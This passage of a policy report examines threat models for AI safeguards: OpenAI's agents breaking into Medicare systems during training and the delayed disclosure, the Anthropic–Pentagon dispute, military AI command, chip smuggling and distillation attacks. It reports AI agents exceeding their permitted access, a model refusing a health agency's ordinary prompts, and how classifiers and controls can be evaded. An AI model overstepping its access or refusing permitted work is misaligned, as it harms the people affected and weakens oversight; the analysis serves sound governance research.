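| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | Better monitoring by OpenAI |
| From the record to the first email | At least 29 days | A reporting deadline |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | A government contact who expects such reports |

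If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, a 15-day deadline would have shortened the delay of about 92 days by 14 days, and a 72-hour deadline would have shortened it by 26. Such deadlines run from when the company discovers the breach, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time. Preventing most of the delay would require a safeguard against carelessness, such as a standard for how closely a developer must monitor agents that can reach the internet.

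It is unclear whether OpenAI also tried to conceal the breach during the 29 days. Its email described what the model had done and offered a briefing, which a company trying to hide the breach would be unlikely to do. By 24 August, however, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), and it did not contact Australia until more than two weeks later. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

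### Can governance depend on the developer's cooperation?

Sawaf (2026) argues in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* that no arrangement of this kind can be adequate. Sawaf compares governing to refereeing and auditing, which no longer count as such when a party judges itself. For example, a football team that officiates its own match has no referee, even if its players are fair.

Sawaf ranks threats from contained harms, such as a user believing a false answer, through deliberate misuse, to AI systems that take serious action nobody approved. An adequate framework has to work against all of them. Company safeguards fail this test because the company can remove them. Regulation fails because it depends on what companies report about their AI systems. A scheme that gives firms an incentive to disclose their risks fails if a firm declines to take part or does not know what its system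 is doing. All three depend on the company's intentions and knowledge, which become less reliable as threats become more serious. In the Medicare breach, for example, which came after Sawaf wrote the paper, even an honest OpenAI would have had nothing to report for up to 54 days.

Sawaf cites the March 2023 open letter as evidence that cooperation is fragile. The letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but no AI provider paused. Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026, but it chose the timing and length itself.

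One reason to rely on developers is that only insiders can see deeply into a model, as Sawaf accepts. Another is that developers employ most of the people who understand these systems. Arnold and Llerena note that American states often lack the resources and expertise to assess serious national security risks. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), defends SB 53's approach on similar grounds. The technology changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, so the state lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence and has government bodies verify it. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, which suggests that other employers find it hard to keep such people.

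The Medicare breach also supports this side. Services Australia did not detect the intrusion in the 83 days before OpenAI's email, and the information came from OpenAI's own review. An outside inspector would have struggled to search billions of runs. Companies that volunteer such findings also attract more scrutiny than companies that keep quiet, so a regulator that punishes every disclosure may soon receive fewer.

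Self-regulation is a reasonable part of the defence against carelessness, because a careless firm wants to find its mistakes and is best placed to find them. It is much weaker against a firm under competitive pressure, and nearly useless against concealment or leaders who misuse the models, because people who know the system well can hide misconduct more easily. Sawaf's objection is strongest for these actors. But a safeguard that works only against careless firms is still worth having if its drafters state that limit, so requiring one framework to work against every actor seems too strict.

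Sawaf's precedents also involve more cooperation than the argument accounts for. Drug regulators examine trials that the manufacturer has run, and it cooperates because it cannot otherwise sell the drug. The law can put similar pressure on an AI developer that wants to release a model. It can apply less pressure when the developer only wants to use the model internally, because none of the four instruments requires outside approval for internal use.

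Sawaf proposes a "judgment layer", run by someone other than the developer, that sits between an AI system and its users and can block requests or answers. The paper presents no tests of it and leaves the technical details to later work. OpenAI's agents broke into other people's systems during internal training and evaluation, so a layer between the model and its customers would not have stopped them. The developer would also have to send its internal runs through the layer, and an inspector would have to check that it did. Governments would write the layer's rules, which would give them influence over every answer the model produced, so safeguards would need to constrain governments too.

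## Safeguards against militaries and governments

A government can be an AI company's customer, but it has four powers that other customers lack. It can classify its use of a model, so that the supplier, the press and most legislators never hear of it. It can change or reinterpret the law to allow itself to do something the law used to forbid. It can compel a company to supply it, and it can replace a company that refuses.

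These powers undermine most of the five tests at once. A government can hide a breach by classifying it, and a government that controls the law also controls much of the punishment for breaking it. It can compel whoever operates the safeguard to follow its orders, and it can bypass the control point by turning to a rival supplier.

But few officials hold all four powers. An intelligence analyst who looks up a former partner can't rewrite the law or hire another AI company. A general can keep a programme secret but still needs lawyers and a budget. A defence secretary or a president can use all four, at least for a time. A threat model that lists only "the government" is therefore too vague for testing a safeguard.

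### How civilian AI law treats military use

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold, deployed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, regardless of who is acting, so it covers a private contractor's targeting software as well as an army's. A company that sells one product for both civilian and military use has to comply with the Act, but the Act does not cover the army's use of that product. If the army lends the product to the police, the Act covers the police's use.

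The Act's preamble justifies this exception mainly on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a more suitable framework for lethal force. Other civilian rules make similar exceptions. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI does not cover national defence or require its parties to apply it to national security work. California's SB 53 excludes "a lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk.

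These exclusions at least make it clear that the rules do not constrain armies. But whereas a design basis threat leaves the strongest attackers to the state, the actor excluded from the AI Act is the state, which is left to restrain itself.

A government is also the first to decide what counts as national security. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2020, in cases about phone and internet records, that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. Judges may therefore also be able to review whether an AI system falls under the AI Act's national security exclusion, but only if someone brings a case, which is hard to do when the programme is secret.

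The remaining safeguards are the laws of war, domestic constitutional law, the military's own directives and the terms on which companies supply their models. Those supply terms became the subject of an unusually public dispute in 2026.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts about the government's use of Anthropic's model Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) used a special version called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

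The two prohibitions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical way to enforce its terms. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services.

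Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department the same day, published an account of it on 28 February and added stricter wording on surveillance on 2 March.

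On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two different laws. The next day, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had assigned challenges under one of the laws to the federal appeals court in Washington.

The two courts ruled differently. Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August, finding them unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April, the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary, the judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war. On 25 September,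 they upheld that designation two to one.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would grant it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin's ruling still blocks the wider bans covering federal agencies and contractors' unrelated business.

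### Who should decide what is lawful?

The government's case rests partly on democracy. Voters can remove the officials who decide how the armed forces fight, but nobody elected Anthropic. Hegseth told the company that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of something the military has come to depend on.

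The other part is practical, since a commander has to know that a system will work when troops need it. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the Washington court's opinion, took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Michael claimed that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time to ask for an exception to its terms.

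There was also a small civilian precedent in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the standard commercial version of Claude and it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic fixed the problem once it learned of it, and Lin saw no sign of malice or negligence. But a delay that is only an annoyance to a public health agency could lead to deaths in combat.

This is a good argument against a supplier that wants to approve each operation. It is less persuasive against a limit that both sides agree on in advance, because officers can plan around it, as they do with the range of an aircraft. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy.

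The department also denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The department could still have had a reasonable objection to the terms it refused, because somebody has to decide when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance, and it may not have wanted a vendor to make that decision.

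An "any lawful use" standard constrains a president much less than an analyst. An analyst's superiors can punish a violation, while the president appoints the people who interpret the law. Government lawyers decide first what is lawful, often in secret, and a court may never review their decision. Congress could address both sides' concerns by writing the two prohibitions into statute, so that elected representatives set the limit and no company needs a veto.

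### Was Anthropic an adversary?

Both designations came from laws about threats to the military's supply chain, and each law has its own threat model. Section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The department's 2012 instructions for the law's predecessor described these adversaries as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The law omits the usual procedures for excluding a contractor. Lin wrote that this is presumably because most hostile adversaries are foreign and have no right to those procedures.

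The government's account of what Anthropic could do changed during the case. Michael's memo warned that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it could not access a model once the department had deployed it. The model does not change by itself, and the department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it.

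The government then argued that the danger was a "poisoned" new version. Lin replied that many other defence suppliers could also slip something harmful into an update. The government's distrust set Anthropic apart from them, but the evidence supporting that distrust was thin. It was mostly the company's public statements and a question one of its executives had asked about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

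The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the Washington court's majority held that this requires no bad motive. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the department cannot keep using old versions forever.

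Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the verbs around "manipulate", such as "sabotage", show that Congress had deception in mind, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The trade association CCIA likewise complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors more uncertain.

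The majority's reading gives a coherent but very broad threat model. It could cover almost any company that updates its software and limits how customers use it. A law written to keep out saboteurs then becomes a way to bargain over contract terms, and its hurried procedure is better suited to a hidden enemy than to a supplier that is still negotiating.

The designation also went further than the problem seemed to require. If the department feared depending on a supplier whose terms it disliked, it could have stopped buying from Anthropic, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the changeover. The government said that this would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, but Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already cover risky subcontractors. The Washington majority, however, accepted that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to examining each contractor's use of Claude.

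### Which officials would OpenAI's safeguards stop?

OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. The agreement has three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. Unlike Claude Gov's safeguards, OpenAI's don't rely on contract terms alone. OpenAI also runs the model itself in the cloud, adds its own classifiers, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the government.

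In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". How fair that is depends on which official the safeguards have to stop. The table gives a rough judgement for three officials.

| Safeguard | Analyst breaking the rules alone | Agency head with a secret programme | Defence secretary or president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only deployment | Strong; the analyst can't copy the model | Moderate; rules out weapons that must work without a connection | Weak; another supplier may hand over its weights |
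| OpenAI's classifiers | Fairly strong against open requests | Weak if the work resembles ordinary foreign intelligence | Weak; can demand their removal and threaten to leave |
| Cleared OpenAI staff | Moderate; they may notice and report it | Moderate, if they can see the programme | Weak; the government controls their clearances |
| Contract terms | Strong; superiors have reason to enforce them | Moderate; government lawyers may object | Weak; can reinterpret them or change supplier |

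Cloud-only deployment is an improvement on a contract alone. OpenAI keeps the weights and can update or withdraw the model, which Anthropic could not do with a deployed copy of Claude Gov. OpenAI also argues that its agreement rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on board. This holds for a drone that has lost its connection, but is less convincing for one that stays in contact with a data centre, where a model could choose targets and send them over the network.

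The classifiers have to detect surveillance from the requests they receive. This is fairly easy when an analyst asks for a list of an American's movements. It is harder when someone uploads a table of numbered phones and asks which ones travel together, because nothing in the request shows whose phones they are.

Cleared staff could supply some of that context, but they are also the most exposed to pressure, because the government can withdraw their clearances and secrecy law limits what they may tell colleagues or the public. The agreement would be stronger if they had a guaranteed way to raise concerns with someone outside the department, such as a congressional committee.

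The contract allows "all lawful purposes", and many of its limits refer back to existing rules. For example, the department may not let the model independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", but the department writes that policy itself. Its current directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily mean that a person must approve each strike.

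OpenAI says a later change in law or policy would make no difference, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. The published wording supports this only in part. It gives a date for Directive 3000.09, but in a sentence about testing. The clause on human control has no date, and the contract lists surveillance laws without dates. A future secretary could argue that these undated references mean whatever rules are in force at the time.

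The amendment of 2 March prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought from commercial sources. This closed an important gap, because the original wording relied on constitutional and statutory limits, which do not clearly prevent an agency from buying such data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The new wording still covers only surveillance that is "intentional" or "deliberate", so an agency could say it had collected information about Americans by accident while watching foreigners.

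OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks the terms, but it might then face measures like those the government took against Anthropic. Anthropic told Lin's court that reinstating those measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. OpenAI opposed the designation and asked the department to offer every AI company the same terms. If all the leading suppliers insisted on the same limits, a government would find it much harder to avoid those limits by switching.

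### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft had already tried to enforce a ban on mass surveillance of civilians, although it couldn't readily monitor whether customers complied. In August 2025, the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

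Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military. In May it said it had found no evidence of the military using its products to harm people in Gaza, but conceded that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. After the newspaper reports, it opened a second review. On 25 September, its president, Brad Smith, announced that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

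In this review, Microsoft relied on its own business records, such as accounts, emails and internal documents, because its privacy commitments forbade it from reading the customer's files. Smith thanked the *Guardian* for information that the company could not have obtained itself. According to the newspaper, the system had been running since 2022, so roughly three years passed before anybody enforced the terms.

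The terms eventually had an effect because Microsoft ran the service and could switch parts of it off. But the *Guardian* also reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre soon after the August story and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The surveillance may well have continued elsewhere after Microsoft stopped supporting it.

If cloud providers read every customer's files, they would detect such breaches sooner, but they would also see the files of hospitals, banks and newspapers. A more modest option is to require some government customers to accept an independent inspector with the right clearances. Billing records can also help, since a sudden need for thousands of terabytes of storage is a good reason to ask questions, even though the records don't show what the files contain.

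### Protecting a force from its own commander

Contracts and cloud controls deal with a government as a customer. A military that automates its own chain of command creates a different problem, which Torges (2026) analyses in *Single points of failure in military AI command* for the research organisation Forethought. Armies depend on obedience but leave a little room for judgement. A soldier may question an order that doesn't fit the situation, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is manifestly unlawful. This discretion makes it hard for one corrupt or deceived person at the top to misuse the whole force.

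Automation removes that protection one layer of command at a time. With "loyal wingman" drones, one crewed aircraft directs several autonomous ones, which replace pilots who could have refused orders. The next step is a lead drone that receives a broad objective, such as suppressing air defences, and plans the individual attacks for a swarm. If higher layers of command are automated too, one person could eventually direct an entire force that carries out every order.

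Replacing officers with copies of one AI model can make it more likely that an unlawful order is carried out. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the order must pass through ten officers, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten comply is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. Ten copies of a model with the same 30 per cent chance of refusing will tend to make the same choice. The chance that they all comply is therefore close to 70 per cent, or 100 per cent if the military has trained the model never to refuse.

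Torges identifies three actors who could exploit such a force: outside attackers, insiders, and misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims their makers did not intend. Nuclear powers have long faced a similar concentration of force in a few hands, and Torges draws three kinds of safeguard from their experience.

| Safeguard | What it does | Main target | Commander's likely view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | Checks that orders are genuine, for instance with cryptographic codes | Outside attackers | Welcome; it protects the commander's control |
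| Containment | Limits how much of the force any one part can reach, and avoids a flaw that all parts share | Misaligned or hijacked systems | Mostly welcome |
| Soundness of command | Requires a second party's consent, or lets subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality | Insiders at the top | Often unwelcome; it limits the commander |

The safeguards cannot replace one another. Perfect authentication does not stop a president or general who is staging a coup, because the orders are genuine. It could even help the plotter, since nobody lower down could forge an order calling off the attack. Containment limits the damage if one system goes wrong, but a commander at the top may still have authority over every system.

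Commanders resist soundness of command because it is the only one of the three that constrains them, and their agreement is usually needed to introduce it. Commanders who have no thought of a coup can also have legitimate reasons to resist it. A second approval takes time, an enemy might kill or jam the second party, and a force can't act as a unit if each part follows its own judgement. Competition between states strengthens these objections, because each state will fear that its rivals' forces react faster.

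The dispute with Anthropic was partly about this kind of safeguard. A model that refuses certain orders is like a subordinate with narrow grounds for refusal, and a supplier that chooses those grounds has some power over the commander. The democratic objection is much weaker if the power to refuse belongs to another officer, a judge or a legislator, and if a legislature sets the grounds for refusal. If the commander is reluctant to accept such a check, legislators can make funding for autonomous systems conditional on it. They would do best to act before the systems are in service, while human officers can still refuse orders.

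### The false report on a Chinese ship

Some military dangers come from error rather than from an attacker or an abuse of power. In September 2026, CNN reported that the United States had come close to military action against a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. *The Pentagon, China, AI and PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) discusses the story. An analyst at a special operations command had produced the report using a chatbot, which misidentified the ship's cargo. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered how the analyst had produced it. One of CNN's sources said the mistake "almost started a war".

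Hardly any of the safeguards discussed so far would have helped. The analyst wanted to get the answer right, and the commanders' orders would have been genuine. Using a chatbot to help write an intelligence report is lawful, and neither Anthropic's two prohibitions nor OpenAI's three red lines cover it. People made the decisions throughout, so a rule requiring human control would not have prevented the error.

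Shostack treats the threat as overreliance, or too much trust in a model's output. To counter it, analysts can complete a checklist stating whether they have verified the key facts, and commanders can ask which parts of a report came from AI. Shostack reports no trial of such a checklist, but it seems well suited to people who want to avoid mistakes. An official looking for a pretext to attack would tick the boxes regardless. A second team that checks the evidence independently could catch both honest errors and pretexts, provided it does not report to the official who wants the operation.

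## Intermediaries: cloud providers, resellers, contractors and chip distributors

Most users get AI chips and models through an intermediary rather than from the company that designed or trained them. They rent computing from a cloud provider, use an application that another firm built, or buy servers from a distributor. In a threat model, an intermediary can be a control point that stops another actor, a weak link that another actor deceives, or an accomplice that knows what its customer is doing and helps anyway.

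A control point needs clear instructions about which customers to check, what to look for and whom to tell. A weak link needs help with verification, such as access to ownership records and warnings from other sellers, because ordering it to be more careful achieves little if it cannot spot a good forgery. An accomplice will falsify any form, so constraining one takes surprise inspections and penalties larger than its profit.

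A company can play several of these roles at once. Its compliance staff may check customers honestly while a sales manager helps one of those customers cheat.

### What each intermediary can do

The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists the actors in the AI supply chain and suggests tasks for each, treating intermediaries mostly as helpers. The table summarises its suggestions for four intermediaries and adds how each could become a weak link or an accomplice.

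| Intermediary | Suggested task | As a weak link | As an accomplice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Protect developers' weights with physical and computer security | Rents computing to a front company | Ignores signs of who the real customer is |
| Model-hosting site | Set terms of use; watch for misuse and report it | Accepts a harmful model with a harmless description | Leaves the model up after complaints |
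| Application builder | Add safeguards that suit the application, using information from the developer | Passes on requests that users have disguised | Sells an application designed to get round the developer's safeguards |
| App store | Set terms of use; monitor; add safeguards to any model it runs directly | Approves an application that hides its purpose | Keeps a profitable application on sale |

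Rules should require intermediaries to provide only information they can obtain. A cloud provider knows who pays and how much computing they use, but may not know what they use it for, as Microsoft found with its Israeli military customer. An application builder can read the requests but may know nothing about the person sending them except an email address.

### Export controls on AI chips

American export controls on AI chips apply to the companies that sell chips and servers, but they are meant to constrain the AI programmes of rival states, chiefly China. Since October 2022, sellers have needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China.

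Chips are a good control point because Chinese chips are considerably weaker than American ones, according to *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026). China can legally import some less powerful Nvidia chips, but a Chinese developer that wants the best ones has to get around the export rule. It can buy them through a shell company in another country or rent chips that stay abroad.

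In a typical shell purchase, a company in South-East Asia orders servers and declares that it will use them there. Brokers then send the servers on to China. The seller's paperwork shows a lawful sale.

In March 2026, authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers in the largest known chip-smuggling scheme. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes false documents and dummy equipment that passed audits. A new indictment in December added Shuwei Sam Shao, a Chinese executive who allegedly used his companies to hide orders for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider. The Justice Department says one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems (The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026)).

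If the allegations are true, Super Micro was a control point with accomplices inside it, and the inspectors who accepted the replica servers were a weak link. Clearer instructions to the compliance department would not have helped much against a co-founder, but it might have helped if the inspectors had tested the machines rather than just looked at them.

In another case from March 2026, the FBI arrested three people who had allegedly signed false statements that 750 servers worth about $170 million were not going to China.

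Sellers also have little commercial reason to look hard for diversion, since they have already been paid. In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". An opinion article in CyberScoop contrasts his statement with the charges prosecutors brought against six men within three weeks in 2026.

### How many chips get through

The best estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had brought computing power equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure is about a third of China's total AI computing power.

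Epoch AI estimated the scale of chip diversion to China in two ways and combined the results. The first method starts with alleged cases of diversion, discounts them for false reports and chips that never arrived, and then scales up for undiscovered cases. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by how much each one sells. The central estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000, respectively.

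The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's main assumption was that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of it, but it allowed for a share anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases together account for about 250,000 of the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's table of diversion cases. No court has yet ruled on the Super Micro charges. The Megaspeed figure is based on the gap between the 136,000 chips that the company reportedly imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia found at its sites. Epoch AI treated the two cases as separate, but the December indictment links them, so some chips may have been counted twice.

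CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI later estimated 169,000 for the same year. Epoch AI based its grey-market estimate largely on the CNAS method, so the agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

Despite these figures, the controls can still limit how many chips a buyer gets. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the same budget buys between half and two-thirds as many. That hurts a start-up more than a state-backed programme. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so the United States has to intercept them before they arrive or punish someone outside China.

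### Verifying where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some way to tell whether anyone had diverted exported AI chips. The options include on-site inspections, statements from the company that holds the chips, and "pings", signals that a chip answers to help establish its location. On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed a group of chip bills that committee members wanted in the annual defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)).

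The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that they could track the chips (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

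One way to design a ping relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the computer times the reply. If the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no further away than

d = c × t / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply within 4 milliseconds must come from less than 600 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a computer in Singapore. The chip's owner can delay a reply and make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer without getting hold of the key.

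Whether any of these methods is good enough depends on who has the chip:

| | Careless reseller | Smuggler | State that has the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the method must withstand | Poor records and unasked questions | Forged papers, replica servers and false excuses | Laboratory attacks on the chip, with no time limit |
| Company statement | Useful; it makes the reseller find out where the chips went | Nearly useless alone | Useless |
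| On-site inspection | Strong | Moderate if inspectors arrive unannounced and test the machines | None; inspectors can't get in |
| Signed and timed ping | Strong | Fairly strong; missing chips don't answer | Weak; the state can keep chips offline or try to extract their keys |

The inspection option has a flaw that matters only for smugglers. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, points out that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be a surprise. A smuggler who knows the date can borrow servers or build replicas. A careless reseller would do neither, so scheduled inspections would work well enough for careless resellers.

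A smuggler can plausibly claim that a few unresponsive chips are broken, but not several thousand. If that many are unresponsive, the seller can refuse further orders. This deters a cloud company that wants to keep buying, but not a shell company whose owners plan to abandon it after one large purchase.

A state that already has the chips can leave the pings unanswered. The missing replies would reveal the loss but would not stop the chips from working. If the state's engineers extract a chip's key, they could put it in another device near the trusted computer and have that device answer instead. A mechanism that defeats a dishonest employee or trader may not withstand a government, as with the seals that the IAEA took over from domestic use. Congress could still reasonably adopt the cheaper mechanism, as long as Congress claims only that it detects diversion by commercial intermediaries.

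### Rented computing

A Chinese company that can rent a chip doesn't need to smuggle it. Huang told senators in December 2026 that there is "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them. Until autumn 2026, renting chips from a data centre outside China was generally legal. Representative Josh Gottheimer complained that adversaries could avoid the controls "by simply renting what they can't buy" (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)).

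The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires sellers to have a licence to supply chips to an overseas data centre that rents significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Sellers and data centres must investigate who owns or controls their customers. The rule exempts ordinary recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

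"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The rule adds together data centres that share work over a network. A company could still rent smaller amounts from many unconnected operators. That is a poor way to train a large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but it could work well for running an existing one.

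The duty depends on the seller's "knowledge" of how the customer will use the chips. American export rules count being aware that a use is highly probable as knowledge, so a seller can't avoid the duty by not asking. The licence requirement also covers chips whose owner later starts serving Chinese customers. Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

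The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it aims to stop evasion through "third countries". Rogelberg reports an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that American sites provide about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American AI chips. ByteDance probably accounts for most of this. The centre expected the company to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 of Nvidia's top chips by the end of 2026, though the figure could be between 10,000 and 200,000.

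This gap is less serious than its legality suggests. American intelligence agencies can monitor computers in the United States more easily than those abroad, which may be why Chinese companies mostly rent in other countries. Some of ByteDance's rentals may serve TikTok's American business rather than a Chinese AI laboratory. But now that renting outside the United States is harder, Chinese companies have more reason to use American sites.

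Customer checks at those sites remain patchy. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report large training runs. The November 2026 rule did not restrict access to American data centres. The Cloud Security Act, which Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily. This would help an honest provider that wants to report a customer but worries about the legal consequences, but a provider that is complicit in the misuse will not report it.

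The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt if the required reports are filed. Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote the centre's study, expects smugglers to shift to Japan, Taiwan and Europe.

### Copying a model through its customers' accounts

A developer that can't get enough chips can also copy from a model that someone else had the chips to train. It can do this through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission.

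Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other technical records, but its post does not include those records. Anthropic competes with all three firms and supports export controls, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The post also does not measure how much the copied answers improved the firms' models.

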